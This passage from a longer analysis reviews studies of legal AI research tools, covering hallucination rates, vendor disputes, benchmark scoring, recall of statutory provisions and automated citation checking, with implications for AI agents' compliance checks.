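The first version of the study, in May 2024, did not include Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. Price's *New Findings* (2024) reproduces a statement in which the company objected that the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI to research statutes and cases, which was not its purpose. The objection was fair, since the tool searches only how-to articles, and this mismatch probably explains most of the incomplete responses. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) also criticized the researchers for quoting a Thomson Reuters executive as saying that retrieval reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero", because he was talking about the Westlaw product, which they had not tested.

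LexisNexis also objected. In *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), its chief product officer told Artificial Lawyer that Daniel Ho, one of the Stanford researchers, had not contacted the company and that the company's own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate.

Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access to the Westlaw tool, and they ran all 202 questions on it between May 23 and 27. LawNext reported that it hallucinated at nearly twice the rate of Lexis+ AI. Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, replied in a post for Thomson Reuters that the company had found about 90% accuracy in its own tests. These used hundreds of real research questions, and two lawyers graded each answer, with a more senior lawyer settling disagreements. Dahn thought the researchers had found more errors partly because they included types of question that Westlaw's customers rarely or never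 ask.

Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) compared the 90% with the study's 42%. This comparison exaggerates the disagreement because the 42% excludes responses that were merely incomplete. But even counting every incomplete response as a success would raise the figure for Westlaw's tool to only 67%.

The unusual questions don't explain the gap either. Practicing lawyers seem least likely to ask questions that rest on false premises or ask for simple facts about cases. Westlaw's tool hallucinated on 10 of those 52 questions (19%) and on 56 of the other 150 (37%), so excluding the unusual questions makes its record worse. Thomson Reuters may have used easier questions of the ordinary types or graded more leniently, but outsiders can't tell without seeing its questions and grading rules.

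Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions to test the publishers' advertised claims that their tools avoided hallucinations, so they do not present their figures as the error rate of everyday use. An agent's compliance check could have an error rate well below 17% on ordinary actions, or above 17% if the agent works in areas where rules change often.

A later complaint is that the tested products no longer exist in the same form. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that LexisNexis released Protégé in January 2025 and Thomson Reuters released its CoCounsel product on Westlaw in August 2025. The complaint is right about the percentages, which describe software from spring 2024, but it is weaker as a defense of the new products. *Farris* shows that CoCounsel could still produce false quotations, and LLRX quotes another legal blog criticizing the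 companies for answering the study with unpublished internal data. The fifty-state statute study by Afane and colleagues tested newer survey tools from both companies, but only on one kind of question.

### The Vals AI study

In 2025, Vals AI, which measures the performance of AI products, invited the most widely used legal research vendors to join a broader test. Its report, *VLAIR* (2025), covers ChatGPT and three smaller legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, but gives no figure for Protégé or for CoCounsel on Westlaw. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that all the market leaders were missing. Some vendors had signed up for legal research as part of an earlier Vals report but dropped out when research became a separate study. The earlier report did test CoCounsel on other tasks.

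Vals also let vendors withdraw at any time before publication, so the published scores come only from companies willing to have them printed. This presumably makes the average look better than the market as a whole. At least one participant was also a Vals customer.

The design was otherwise careful. Six large law firms helped write 200 questions typical of their everyday work, with model answers and sources. Vals collected the responses in July 2025 and removed details that would identify the product. At least two lawyers or law librarians scored each response. Lawyers from a US firm answered the same questions within two weeks and could use any research tool that did not rely on generative AI.

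The graders gave up to three points for accuracy (50% of the final score), up to three for the quality of the sources (40%) and up to two for presentation (10%). The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, the three legal products scored 78% to 81% and ChatGPT, which could search the web, scored 80%. The legal products scored an average of six points higher than ChatGPT on sources.

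The accuracy score is the average number of points per answer, expressed as a percentage of the three-point maximum. A correct answer with at most minor omissions earned three points, one that reached the right conclusion with small errors or omissions earned two, one with serious errors or omissions earned one, and a wrong or missing answer earned none. A score of 80% therefore means that answers averaged 2.4 points, not that 80% of them were right.

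A product that answers 100 questions scores 80% if 80 answers earn the full three points and 20 earn none, so one answer in five is wrong. It also scores 80% if 40 answers earn three points and 60 earn two, in which case every conclusion is correct but those 60 answers have some flaw. The published average is therefore consistent with any share of wrong or missing answers from 0 to 20%. The number of zeros would be much more useful for a check that turns each answer into a decision.

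The AI products scored higher than the lawyers on 75% of the questions, but the lawyers had fewer zeros. Vals attributes this pattern to the lawyers' shorter answers, which were often correct but lacked points in the reference answer.

One question asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has authority over nonprofit organizations and trade associations. It generally does not, but there are exceptions, such as an association that does business for its members' profit. The lawyers, who might be the people reviewing the software's decisions, focused on the general definition, did not explain the exceptions and scored 18%, while the AI products scored 80% to 100%. A compliance check based on the lawyers' answer might let such an association ignore a rule that binds it.

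The AI products did worse when the meaning of a question depended on professional context. When asked about a "sponsor" selling through an unlicensed broker in California, some answered as if the question were about real estate instead of securities. The lawyers understood the question and got full marks, while the products scored between 3% and 80%. An agent's description of its own action could contain the same kind of ambiguity.

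Fourteen of the questions involved the law of more than one jurisdiction, and scores on these were 14 points lower on average. Only ChatGPT's score did not drop. The size of the difference is uncertain with so few questions, but a drop is consistent with the difficulty of distinguishing similar rules from different states. On a question about hospitals' financial assistance forms, none of the legal products identified Colorado, whose legislature had just repealed its law on the subject.

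Vals also made the search easier than it would be for many agents, because each question came with an instruction such as "Search California primary law". An agent that ships goods from one state to a customer in another first has to work out which law applies, and a mistake there can make even an accurate search useless.

### A trial with law students

A bad answer does less harm if the person using the tool catches it. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that measured the work people handed in after using AI, rather than the AI's raw output. According to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025), the participants were 127 law students at Minnesota and Michigan. They completed six assignments that a junior lawyer might get, such as analyzing a complaint or drafting a persuasive letter.

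Each student did two assignments without AI, two with Vincent AI, and two with o1-preview. Vincent AI is a retrieval tool from vLex, while o1-preview is an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering but had no legal collection to search. The researchers randomized which assignments went with which tool (Michigan Law Quadrangle, 2025), so better students or easier assignments are unlikely to account for the differences. vLex and OpenAI provided free access but no funding.

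The researchers found three hallucinations in the work done with Vincent AI and 11 in the work done with o1-preview. vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025) reports four for students working without AI. If every student finished every assignment, each condition had 254 assignments, so even the highest rate, with o1-preview, was about one hallucination per 23 assignments.

The difference between three and four hallucinations is too small to be meaningful. The gap between three and 11 suggests that the tools differ, but a split at least that uneven would occur about 6% of the time even if both tools were equally prone to hallucination and each error was independent. The trial supports the modest conclusion in the working paper's abstract that students using the retrieval tool produced roughly as many hallucinations as students using no AI.

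The trial does not show how many errors would reach an agent that acts on the tool's answers directly, because the students may have deleted false citations before handing in their work. In terms of the formula for reported court cases, the trial measures *e* (the errors the software makes) multiplied by *m* (the share that people miss), whereas the agent would be exposed to all of *e*.

The better grades also have limited relevance to compliance checks. Both tools improved overall quality on four of the six assignments, mostly by making the work clearer, better organized and more professional, but the evidence that they improved accuracy was mixed. If an agency wrongly withholds a claimant's benefits, a well-written explanation doesn't help the claimant and may make a reviewer more willing to approve the decision.

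### Why the error rates are not comparable

The figures from these studies are not directly comparable, and accuracy scores are not hallucination rates. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) is therefore wrong to take the Vals accuracy scores to mean that roughly one response in five contains errors and then conclude that the best legal tools hallucinate "somewhere between 15% and 25% of the time". It would also be wrong to compare Westlaw's 33% in 2024 with the 20% shortfall in the 2025 Vals accuracy scores and conclude that the error rate had fallen by about 40%.

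The scoring rules can rank the same answers in opposite orders. If an answer reaches the right conclusion but gets an irrelevant date wrong, Magesh and colleagues would count it as a hallucination, while a Vals grader could give it two points out of three. If a well-cited answer contains nothing false but leaves out an important exception, Magesh and colleagues would count it as accurate, while the Vals grader might give it only one point. One study's rate can't be converted into the other's, because the conversion depends on how often each kind of flaw occurs, which neither study reports.

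The questions differ as well. Magesh and colleagues chose hard ones, including trick questions, whereas law firms supplied Vals with typical work and Vals specified where the products should search. The tests were more than a year apart and had no product in common. The general models are also hard to compare, because GPT-4 answered without looking anything up in the 2024 test and ChatGPT could search the web in 2025. The newer tools may well be much better, but measuring the difference would require the same questions and grading.

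Unlike Magesh and colleagues, Vals deducts points for omissions. But its graders compared each response with a model answer and combined omissions with every other flaw in a single score. If the law firm's model answer left out an exception, a product that also missed it might lose no points.

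## Tests of whether the tools find all the applicable law

An answer doesn't show which statutes it leaves out, so testing for omissions requires a list of everything the tool should find. Such a list takes a lot of work to compile. One exists for state unemployment law because about half a dozen lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend roughly six months comparing the states' statutes and regulations. They publish the results as 200 pages of tables.

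*AI for Statutory Simplification* (Hariri and Ho, 2025) turned the 2023 tables into a test called LaborBench. Some of the tables list only the states that have a certain kind of provision. Hariri and Ho converted each of these tables into a yes-or-no question, asked it about every state, and counted "no" as the correct answer for any state the lawyers had not listed. This gives every question an answer, but a tool that finds a provision the lawyers overlooked is marked wrong.

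### Results on state unemployment law

Afane and colleagues put 1,647 of these yes-or-no questions, of 40 types, to the survey tools in Westlaw and Lexis+ AI and to STARA, the Stanford research system. They compared the results with those of the standard RAG systems that Hariri and Ho had tested. Recall here is the share of the key's yes answers to which the tool also said yes. Precision is the share of the tool's yes answers that match the key. The F1 score combines the two and is high only when both are:

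F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| System | Recall | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering yes | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Westlaw AI | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Lexis+ AI | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| Standard RAG | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| STARA | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| STARA, after correction of the key | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

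The two commercial tools have similar accuracy but make opposite kinds of errors. At these rates, if 100 provisions existed, Westlaw AI would find 91 of them but also report 91 that did not exist. Lexis+ AI would miss 71 and report 13 that did not exist.

Westlaw AI's high recall is not impressive by itself, because a program that always answers yes has perfect recall. Westlaw AI found 91% of the provisions in the key, but half of its yes answers were wrong, so it raised as many false alarms as it made correct finds. Together with the 9% of provisions it missed, those false alarms bring its total errors to the number of provisions in the key. Since it got 42% of the questions wrong, about 42% of the key's answers must be yes. A program that always answered no would therefore have been right about 58% of the time, the same as Westlaw AI.

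Afane and colleagues conclude that both commercial tools have lower F1 scores than a program that always answers yes. They report that program's score as 0.73 in their introduction and 0.67 in their table, where the precision and recall imply 0.67. But 0.67 assumes that half the correct answers are yes, which is roughly true only of the corrected key. On the original key, the program would score about 0.59, slightly below Westlaw AI's 0.64 and well above Lexis+ AI's 0.41.

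Afane and colleagues describe the standard RAG row as the best system from the earlier study, but its figures match the average that Hariri and Ho reported across their combinations of search methods and models. Hariri and Ho's best combination reached 72% accuracy. All the models dated from 2024, and most were small, cheap versions, so a standard RAG system built today would probably do better.

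### How STARA searches

A standard RAG system gives the model only the few passages that rank highest in the search (at most five sections in Hariri and Ho's tests). STARA has the model read every provision that passes a broad keyword filter, often several thousand, and decide on each one separately. Surani, Gailmard and colleagues (2025) explain in *What Is the Law?* that the software first divides a legal code into pieces of about 1,000 words, then attaches to each piece its headings, the definitions of its terms and the opening words of any list it belongs to. Without those additions, the model could not tell that a line about "efficiencies or cost savings" in the US Code belongs to a plan the President must send to Congress.

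By Afane and colleagues' figures, being this thorough takes about four minutes for one question about one state. That is slow for an agent waiting to make a payment, but an agency could run its recurring questions in advance and rerun them when the law changes.

Surani and colleagues had earlier reported much higher recall for STARA. They tested it on federal crimes against a list of 1,469 provisions from 2019, and it found 99.8% of them plus 514 that were not on the list. But the people who made the list had searched for set phrases such as "shall be fined or imprisoned". Both their search and STARA's keyword filter could miss a crime defined in unusual words, and the recall figure would not reflect it. Surani and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate assumes the list and STARA do not tend to miss the same provisions, even though both used keywords.

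### The food-stamp deduction

STARA was the only one of the three tools to answer correctly for both Alabama (yes) and Alaska (no). Westlaw AI answered yes for both states, and Lexis+ AI answered no for both. A benefits agency that tested the tools on only one of these states would have preferred Westlaw AI if it chose Alabama and rejected it if it chose Alaska.

Westlaw AI wrongly reported this authority in 20 states. Lexis+ AI named only three states, Maine, New Hampshire and Vermont, and Afane and colleagues count all three as correct. For New Hampshire, however, the tool cited a statute on self-employment assistance and added that it "does not explicitly address SNAP overissuances" (SNAP is the current name of the food-stamp program). If New Hampshire does allow the deduction, the tool got the right answer without finding the law that allows it.

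### Search errors and reading errors

STARA missed 69 provisions that were in the key. Two of the 40 question types account for 24 of these: whether claimants may look for only part-time work, and whether the state covers more nonprofit employers than federal law requires. STARA's filter kept a provision only if it contained both a general unemployment term and a term specific to that batch of questions, so some provisions with unusual wording never reached the model. An agent's compliance check would have the same weakness if it filtered provisions by keyword to save money.

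The standard RAG systems had more trouble using the right section than finding it. In a sample of 30 answers that Hariri and Ho checked by hand, the systems retrieved the right section 93% of the time but cited it only 73% of the time. Hariri and Ho had also instructed the models to treat the absence of a relevant citation as a sign that the answer was no. When a model classified none of the retrieved sections as relevant, which happened almost a fifth of the time, recall fell to 12%. A compliance check should therefore escalate when its search finds nothing relevant, unless there is better evidence that no rule exists.

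Westlaw AI often mistook one provision for a similar one. States use a claimant's wages over a "base period", usually a year, to decide who qualifies for unemployment benefits. Many offer an alternative base period to anyone whose wages in the regular one are too low. The Labor Department lists 38 such states, but Westlaw AI reported 49 and Lexis+ AI 19. For Kentucky, Westlaw AI cited a rule that extends the base period only for people who lack wages because of a job-related injury. An agent that relied on this answer could approve claims from people the rule does not cover.

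At least one answer combined a real citation with invented rules. Westlaw AI stated that employers in Tennessee can make voluntary contributions to lower their tax rate, must make them within 120 days of the start of the rate year, and normally cannot get the money back. Afane and colleagues found none of these rules in the cited section, which explains how the state calculates employers' reserve ratios.

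Some of Westlaw AI's errors may be due to its 300-character limit on questions. For a question about farm workers, Lexis+ AI and STARA received more than 1,500 characters of context, including definitions of "farm" and "agricultural labor", while Westlaw AI received only the federal thresholds and a short instruction. Afane and colleagues say the questions themselves were identical for all three tools, but one pair of prompts doesn't match. In the appendix, Lexis+ AI and STARA are asked whether the state has specific provisions on alcohol and drugs, while Westlaw AI is asked whether the state considers employers other than the last one when it disqualifies someone for gross misconduct. Either the appendix contains a mistake or Westlaw AI was given a different question.

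Lexis+ AI accepts requests of up to 5,000 characters, but its answers changed with the number of states in the request. Afane and colleagues asked it 24 questions about who is excluded from unemployment insurance, first in a survey of all states and then for three states at a time. Half the answers changed, and accuracy rose from 66% to 83%, so about eight answers became right and about four became wrong. Westlaw AI was consistent on the same 24 questions because it answered yes to all of them, but seven of those answers were wrong.

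The change matters for agents because a compliance check usually concerns one state. The recall of 0.29 comes from the fifty-state survey and may understate what Lexis+ AI would find in a narrower search. But the researchers found similar overall accuracy in both modes in their first trials, and 24 questions on one subject are too few to be conclusive.

### The flaw in the answer key

Afane and colleagues checked STARA's apparent errors against the statutes and found that many were mistakes in the Labor Department lawyers' answer key. STARA had answered yes 181 times where the key had no. In 135 of those cases, the provision existed and the lawyers had left it out. One was West Virginia's authority to deduct food-stamp debts. Another 44 were STARA's reasoning errors, many involving expired rules still printed in the code. In the other two, STARA had cited the wrong state's law. Correcting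 the key raised STARA's measured accuracy from 83% to 92%.

The largest group of missing provisions concerned overpayments, where the state has paid someone too much in unemployment benefits and seeks repayment. The tables listed financial hardship as California's only ground for waiving repayment. But the statute also excuses people who were not at fault if recovering the money would be unfair, and it allows a waiver when the employer induced the overpayment. An agency that used the tables as its agent's rulebook could demand money from people who do not owe it. The tables were wrong on nine of the 31 questions about Michigan and on none about Arizona or Kentucky.

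The corrected score favors STARA because the researchers rechecked only STARA's errors across the whole test. They did not do the same for Westlaw AI because it had 596 apparent false positives and its long answers took too long to verify. On the five types of question for which they give results, 11 of Westlaw AI's 84 apparent false positives turned out to be correct. If that share held for all 596, its accuracy would rise by about five points, to around 63%. Lexis+ AI's accuracy might rise only a little or even fall, since any "no" it gave for one of the added provisions would now be wrong.

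The correction also could not reveal provisions that both STARA and the lawyers had missed, because nobody systematically rechecked the questions that both had answered no. All 135 additions were provisions STARA had found, so adding them could only raise its recall, and the corrected figure of 0.89 is probably too high. Daniel Ho also has a conflict of interest, because he helped develop STARA and is an author of both LaborBench and this test. The researchers cite the statutes for many of the corrections, so outsiders can check them, but an independent team should repeat the comparison and score every tool against the same corrected key.

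Even with these reservations, the correction can't explain STARA's lead over the commercial tools, because STARA was already 19 points ahead of Lexis+ AI on the original key. The result is limited to one area of law, and the questions cover only whether a certain kind of provision exists. A check on an agent's action may have to find several provisions and combine them.

### Finding more than one statute

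Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025), in *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark*, measured how often a search finds all the statutes needed to answer a question. They used 6,853 yes-or-no questions from a database of eviction laws, in which legally trained researchers had recorded the answers and supporting statutes. Each search covered the entire code of the relevant state, which ranged from about 11,000 to 156,000 passages. Hariri and Ho's search was easier because it included only unemployment law.

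The best search method put at least one of the right statutes in its top ten results for 69% of the questions, but all of them for only 39%. The 39% figure is somewhat too low, because the researchers had split some questions into several, and not every statute listed for the original question matters for each part. Still, the Montana deduction requires finding all the right statutes, because a search that returns the duty to deduct but misses the exception for agency error would count as finding at least one. Retrieving more text helps, but even the top 100 results contained every listed statute for only 69% of the questions.

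These questions are difficult partly because they share few words with the statutes that answer them. Zheng and colleagues had a model first write out the legal rule that probably applied, then added that text to the search. This raised the share of keyword searches that found at least one right statute in the top ten results from 41% to 51%. The best method improved by only about three percentage points. A compliance check could likewise add a probable rule to its description of the agent's action, although a wrong guess might lead the search to the wrong statutes.

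Even with the correct statutes, the model sometimes answered wrongly. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, was right 48% of the time with no statute, 72% with the statutes the search had found and 78% with the correct ones. Better searching alone could therefore have raised accuracy by only six percentage points. A stronger model would probably interpret the statutes better, but it could not apply an exception that the search had missed unless it had learned that exception in training.

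### What people miss

Lawyers have missed material for as long as they have searched by computer, often without noticing. Blair and Maron's *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (1985) is the classic evidence. It studied searches of about 40,000 documents for two lawyers defending a large corporate lawsuit, using an IBM program called STAIRS. The lawyers said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents on each issue. Two experienced paralegals ran the searches and revised them until the lawyers stated in writing that they were satisfied.

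To find out what the searches had missed, Blair and Maron took samples from parts of the collection that seemed likely to contain more relevant documents. They mixed the samples in with the lawyers' ordinary work, so the lawyers judged them without knowing their source. On average, the searches had found 20% of the relevant documents. This figure is a maximum, because the samples covered only part of the collection.

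The lawyers had not noticed the problem because 79% of the documents they received were relevant. Blair and Maron point out that users see only what the search returns, so they can judge its precision but not its recall. The same is true of someone reviewing a compliance check if she sees only the retrieved statutes. If four out of five retrieved provisions are relevant, the search may look thorough even when it has missed most of the applicable law.

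Much of the problem was vocabulary. The lawyers searched for "accident", but people who might have been to blame had called it an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". Requiring more words in each search made the results manageable but excluded more of the relevant documents. Suppose the searcher has a 70% chance of thinking of each word and a relevant document has a 70% chance of containing it. A search that requires five such words will find a given relevant document with probability (0.7 × 0.7)⁵, or less than 3%.

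The documents in the study were letters, memos and minutes, which vary more in their wording than statutes do, and modern search programs can match meanings as well as words. The 20% figure therefore doesn't estimate how well legal research works today. The lawyers' misplaced confidence is more likely to apply today, since they knew the case well and could revise their searches as often as they liked. The study took six months and cost almost half a million dollars, which helps explain why few people have measured recall so carefully.

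Human editors also miss changes in case law. Lawyers use a citator to check whether a case is still good law. This service lists later decisions and labels those that overrule, criticize or limit the case. In 2018 Paul Hellyer compared the three main American citators: Shepard's on Lexis, KeyCite on Westlaw and BCite on Bloomberg Law. He examined 357 pairs of cases in which at least one citator had labeled the later decision's treatment of the earlier one negative. All three agreed that the treatment was negative in only 53 pairs, according to LLRX's *Is it a "Good" Case?* (2019). Shepard's and KeyCite missed or mislabeled about a third of the negative treatments, and BCite missed or mislabeled more than two-thirds.

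Some of these were disagreements over degree, such as whether a court had criticized a case or merely declined to follow it. But Hellyer found serious errors in all three services. His sample also leaves out any negative treatment that all three missed, so it undercounts omissions, just as LaborBench does when the lawyers and STARA overlook the same provision. A compliance check that assumes a case is still good law because it has no warning flag would repeat these errors.

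Language models could give a second opinion, but they also make mistakes. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested four models on 239 of Hellyer's pairs of cases, giving them the paragraphs in which the later court discussed the earlier case. The best model chose an acceptable label from five broad categories 79% of the time. Always choosing the most common category, which covers cases that a court had limited or distinguished, would have been right 65% of the time. The model recognized 21 of the 30 cases that a court had overruled, reversed or otherwise invalidated, even though the researchers had already found the relevant paragraphs for it.

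## Experiments on automatic citation checking and on missing authority

One way to catch a bad citation before an agent acts is to add a second automatic step that opens each cited source and compares it with the first answer. Several experiments published in 2026 measured how well language models do this. Most used American court decisions, although many compliance checks will depend on statutes, and none had an agent act on the result.

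### Whether models still invent citations

A second step would be less necessary if newer models made fewer errors. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested whether they do in *Who Checks the Citations?*, giving the same 92 drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. They modeled the requests on real filings that contained false citations, such as an objection to an order refusing to waive court fees. The models produced more than 8,000 citations, which they looked up on Westlaw and on CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. They counted a citation as invented if the case did not exist, or if the name belonged to one case and the volume and page number to another.

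Versions of GPT-3.5 invented around 25% of their citations. The best GPT-4o release, from mid-2024, invented 1.23%, but GPT-5.1 invented 6.57%, an increase too large to attribute to chance. The documents averaged about 11 citations each. If errors were independent, a document of that length would have a 13% chance of containing at least one invented citation at GPT-4o's rate and a 53% chance at GPT-5.1's.

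Newer models also cite more cases per document than GPT-3.5 did and choose less famous ones, which are harder to check. That alone can't explain the rise, because the GPT-4o releases cited the most obscure cases of all and still invented the fewest.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6. The test is also weak evidence about systems that look up the law. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on questions drawn from Thai court decisions. The best models almost never invented a citation, and the 13 proprietary models invented none or almost none when they had a search tool.

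Misgrounding is a much bigger problem than fabrication. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without search. Of the 5,140 legal provisions the models cited, 53.2% were correct, 45.2% were real but wrong for the question, and 1.6% did not exist. Another language model assigned these labels, and in 91% of cases it agreed with the lawyers on whether a citation was bad. Retrieval should reduce the 45.2% misgrounding rate, since these models answered from memory.

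### Finding errors in legal briefs

Liu and colleagues then tested whether models can find false citations in finished legal writing. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021 and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 statements about what a court had decided, which language models had written for an earlier study. The researchers compared these statements with the opinions on Westlaw and found that 258 were wrong.

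They ran GPT-5 as an agent that could search CourtListener and the web and read opinions. It kept a list of every citation, quotation and stated holding in an excerpt, marked each one as correct, hallucinated or pending, and updated the list after each step. It had at most 30 steps per excerpt. For comparison, they gave the same kinds of search tools to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Opus 4.8 model. The table shows the share of errors that each system found in the 390 test excerpts.

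| Error | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Case that does not exist | 100% | 94% |
| Name and citation from different cases | 100% | 84% |
| Wrong page of the right case | 53% | 4% |
| Quotation with one or two words replaced | 95% | 72% |
| False account of what the court decided | 83% | 66% |
| All errors (recall) | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| Precision | 40.8% | 76.1% |

These percentages imply that the excerpts contained 314 errors. GPT-5 found 265 of them but also raised about 385 false alarms, while Claude Code found about 197 and raised about 62. GPT-5 is the better choice if missing an error would be very harmful, but if every flag were escalated to a person, it would produce about six times as many false alarms for people to review as Claude Code.

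False alarms would probably make up a larger share of the flags in practice, where errors are likely to be rarer than in the full collection. About a quarter of the citations in that collection contained an error. If only 5% did, and each system flagged correct citations as often as it did in the test, only about one in ten of GPT-5's flags would be right, and one in three of Claude Code's.

GPT-5 missed 49 errors. In 18 cases it ran out of steps before verifying the citation, often after wasting some. It repeated an identical citation lookup in 40% of excerpts, and sometimes it found a passage, searched for it again in different words, and then treated a correct result as doubtful. Another 15 misses came from unreliable behavior, such as stopping early or returning an answer in the wrong format.

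A compliance check could avoid many of these misses by escalating citations it has not finished verifying. In the benchmark, an error counts as missed if the agent never flags it, even if the citation is still marked as pending at the end. The check would also escalate more good citations, since GPT-5 left 33 real ones pending because it could not find them on CourtListener and other searches were inconclusive.

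Paywalls caused much of the trouble with page numbers, because many opinions have them only on Westlaw and Lexis. About a fifth of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. However, citing the wrong page of the right case seldom affects whether an action is lawful. Excluding wrong-page errors raises recall to about 91% for GPT-5 and 75% for Claude Code.

A case missing entirely from the free database is a more serious problem for a compliance check. The test excerpts contained 132 genuine citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, flagged 66% of them as hallucinated, compared with 25% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Code. A check that treated a failed lookup as proof of fabrication would block lawful actions because the authority was behind a paywall.

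Planted errors also differ from the ones that models make on their own. Liu and colleagues created nonexistent cases using random numbers and invented names for the series of law reports. A model that invents a case usually places it in a real series, where it looks more convincing, so the 100% in the first row may be too high. The false accounts of decisions are more realistic because 258 of the 416 in the full collection came from models, though these models are now several years old. The agents also found some natural errors, including more than ten slips that lawyers had made in the original briefs.

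### Comparing a claim with the cited text

An agent that misses an error may have failed to find the source or failed to understand it. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested only the second problem by giving the model the cited text and asking whether it supported the claim. He took citations from real court opinions and briefs and introduced errors into them. In some he substituted an unrelated case, and in others he changed only the page, so that the model received a page about the same dispute that made a different point.

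Fourteen model configurations caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases, but only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. The wrong pages they missed matter more than those in the test by Liu and colleagues, because here the models were given the text and accepted it as support. Westlaw's answer about Alaska was a similar error. Verma left out statutes, so the rates may not apply to them.

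He also tried a stricter prompt, which told the models to look for any quoted words on the page and to reject text that was merely on the same topic. The results for wrong pages in court opinions show what this gained and what it cost:

| Model | Wrong pages caught | Valid citations rejected | Wrong pages caught, strict prompt | Valid citations rejected, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | 4% | 52% | 5% |
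| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 11% | 68% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 60% | 13% | 73% | 20% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60% | 44% | 83% | 64% |

GPT-4o mini caught the most wrong pages under the strict prompt, but only because it rejected most citations, valid or not. Verma concludes that the prompt made models more skeptical without making them more selective. That fits GPT-4o mini, but the strict prompt raised Opus 4.6's rejection rate by 15 percentage points for wrong pages and only one point for valid citations. Opus 4.6 still accepted almost half of the wrong pages.

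The models' explanations were often false too. In one example, a court had quoted a sentence about reading statements in context, citing page 364 of an opinion on the Trump casinos. Verma changed the page to 371, which describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the changed citation and wrote that the opinion "explicitly says" something about context, but the words it attributed to the opinion are not on page 371. In roughly two-thirds of GPT-5's misses, it similarly wrote that the cited page contained the supporting statement. Such an explanation could easily reassure a person reviewing an escalated action.

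A text search, run before any model read the citations, would have prevented many of these misses. When GPT-5 wrongly accepted a page as support for a claim that included a quotation, the quoted words were absent from the page 92% of the time.

Verma's recall figures may be somewhat too low, because a neighboring page can support the same claim by chance. Three legal analysts who labeled a small sample agreed with his labels 84% to 88% of the time.

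Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, got much better results with a different design. They gave seven models the full text of a court opinion and a one-sentence claim about it, and asked whether the opinion supported the claim, contradicted it or did not address it. The 3,396 claims concerned 85 recent decisions of New York's highest court. A language model wrote true claims and then altered them. Some altered claims contradicted the opinion, for example by reversing the outcome or attributing the majority's view to a dissenting judge. Others added something plausible but absent from the opinion, such as a precedent the court never cited.

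The models labeled between 81% and 97% of the claims correctly. They accepted between 3.5% and 19.2% of the claims that the opinion did not support, which matters more for a compliance check. On average, they accepted 4.3% of the claims that the opinion contradicted but 15.4% of those it did not address. A check that approves an action is especially vulnerable to the second kind of error, because a statute that grants no power to deduct a debt usually doesn't mention the deduction at all.

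These results probably overstate the models' ability. Claims that a model has altered on instruction may be easier to spot than a real claim attached to the wrong page. Gemini 3 Flash, which scored highest, had also picked out the example claims from lawyers' briefs and apparently wrote the test claims, so it may have had an advantage in recognizing its own alterations.

However, the scoring is strict. In one decision, the court upheld a conviction under a section of New York's traffic law without describing the offense. A claim that the case involved leaving the scene of an accident with injuries counts as unsupported, even though the section covers that offense. Most models accepted the claim because they relied on memorized law. This mistake would not harm an agent, but a model that fills gaps from memory could also assume a power that one state's statute grants and another's does not.

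Different models tended to fail on different claims. At least three of the seven models mislabeled the same claim in 290 cases, but all seven did so in only eight. If a check required all seven models to accept a claim, at most eight of the roughly 2,550 unsupported claims (0.3%) would pass. The models wrongly rejected an average of 2.2% of the supported claims, so the same rule would reject up to about 15% of those. That would be a good trade for high-stakes actions if the rule worked as well on natural errors, which Demir and Canbaz did not test.

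### When none of the available authorities is right

A model that answers from search results often has to choose among several authorities, and the right one may be missing. Demir tested this situation using CaseHOLD, a collection of legal multiple-choice questions. Each question shows a passage from a court opinion that cites an earlier case, and the model has to choose which of five statements gives the holding for which the court cited that case. Demir added a sixth option, that none of the statements is right, and made it the correct answer in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions by replacing the correct holding with a similar one from another case.

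He compared six generative models with four "decision models", which are built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The table shows the results for five of the ten models.

| Model | Type | Chose a holding when none was right | Abstained when one was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Decision | 30% | 26% |
| pplx-decider | Decision | 57% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 38% | 4% |
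| GPT-6 Luna | Generative | 67% | 3% |
| GPT-4o mini | Generative | 86% | 2% |

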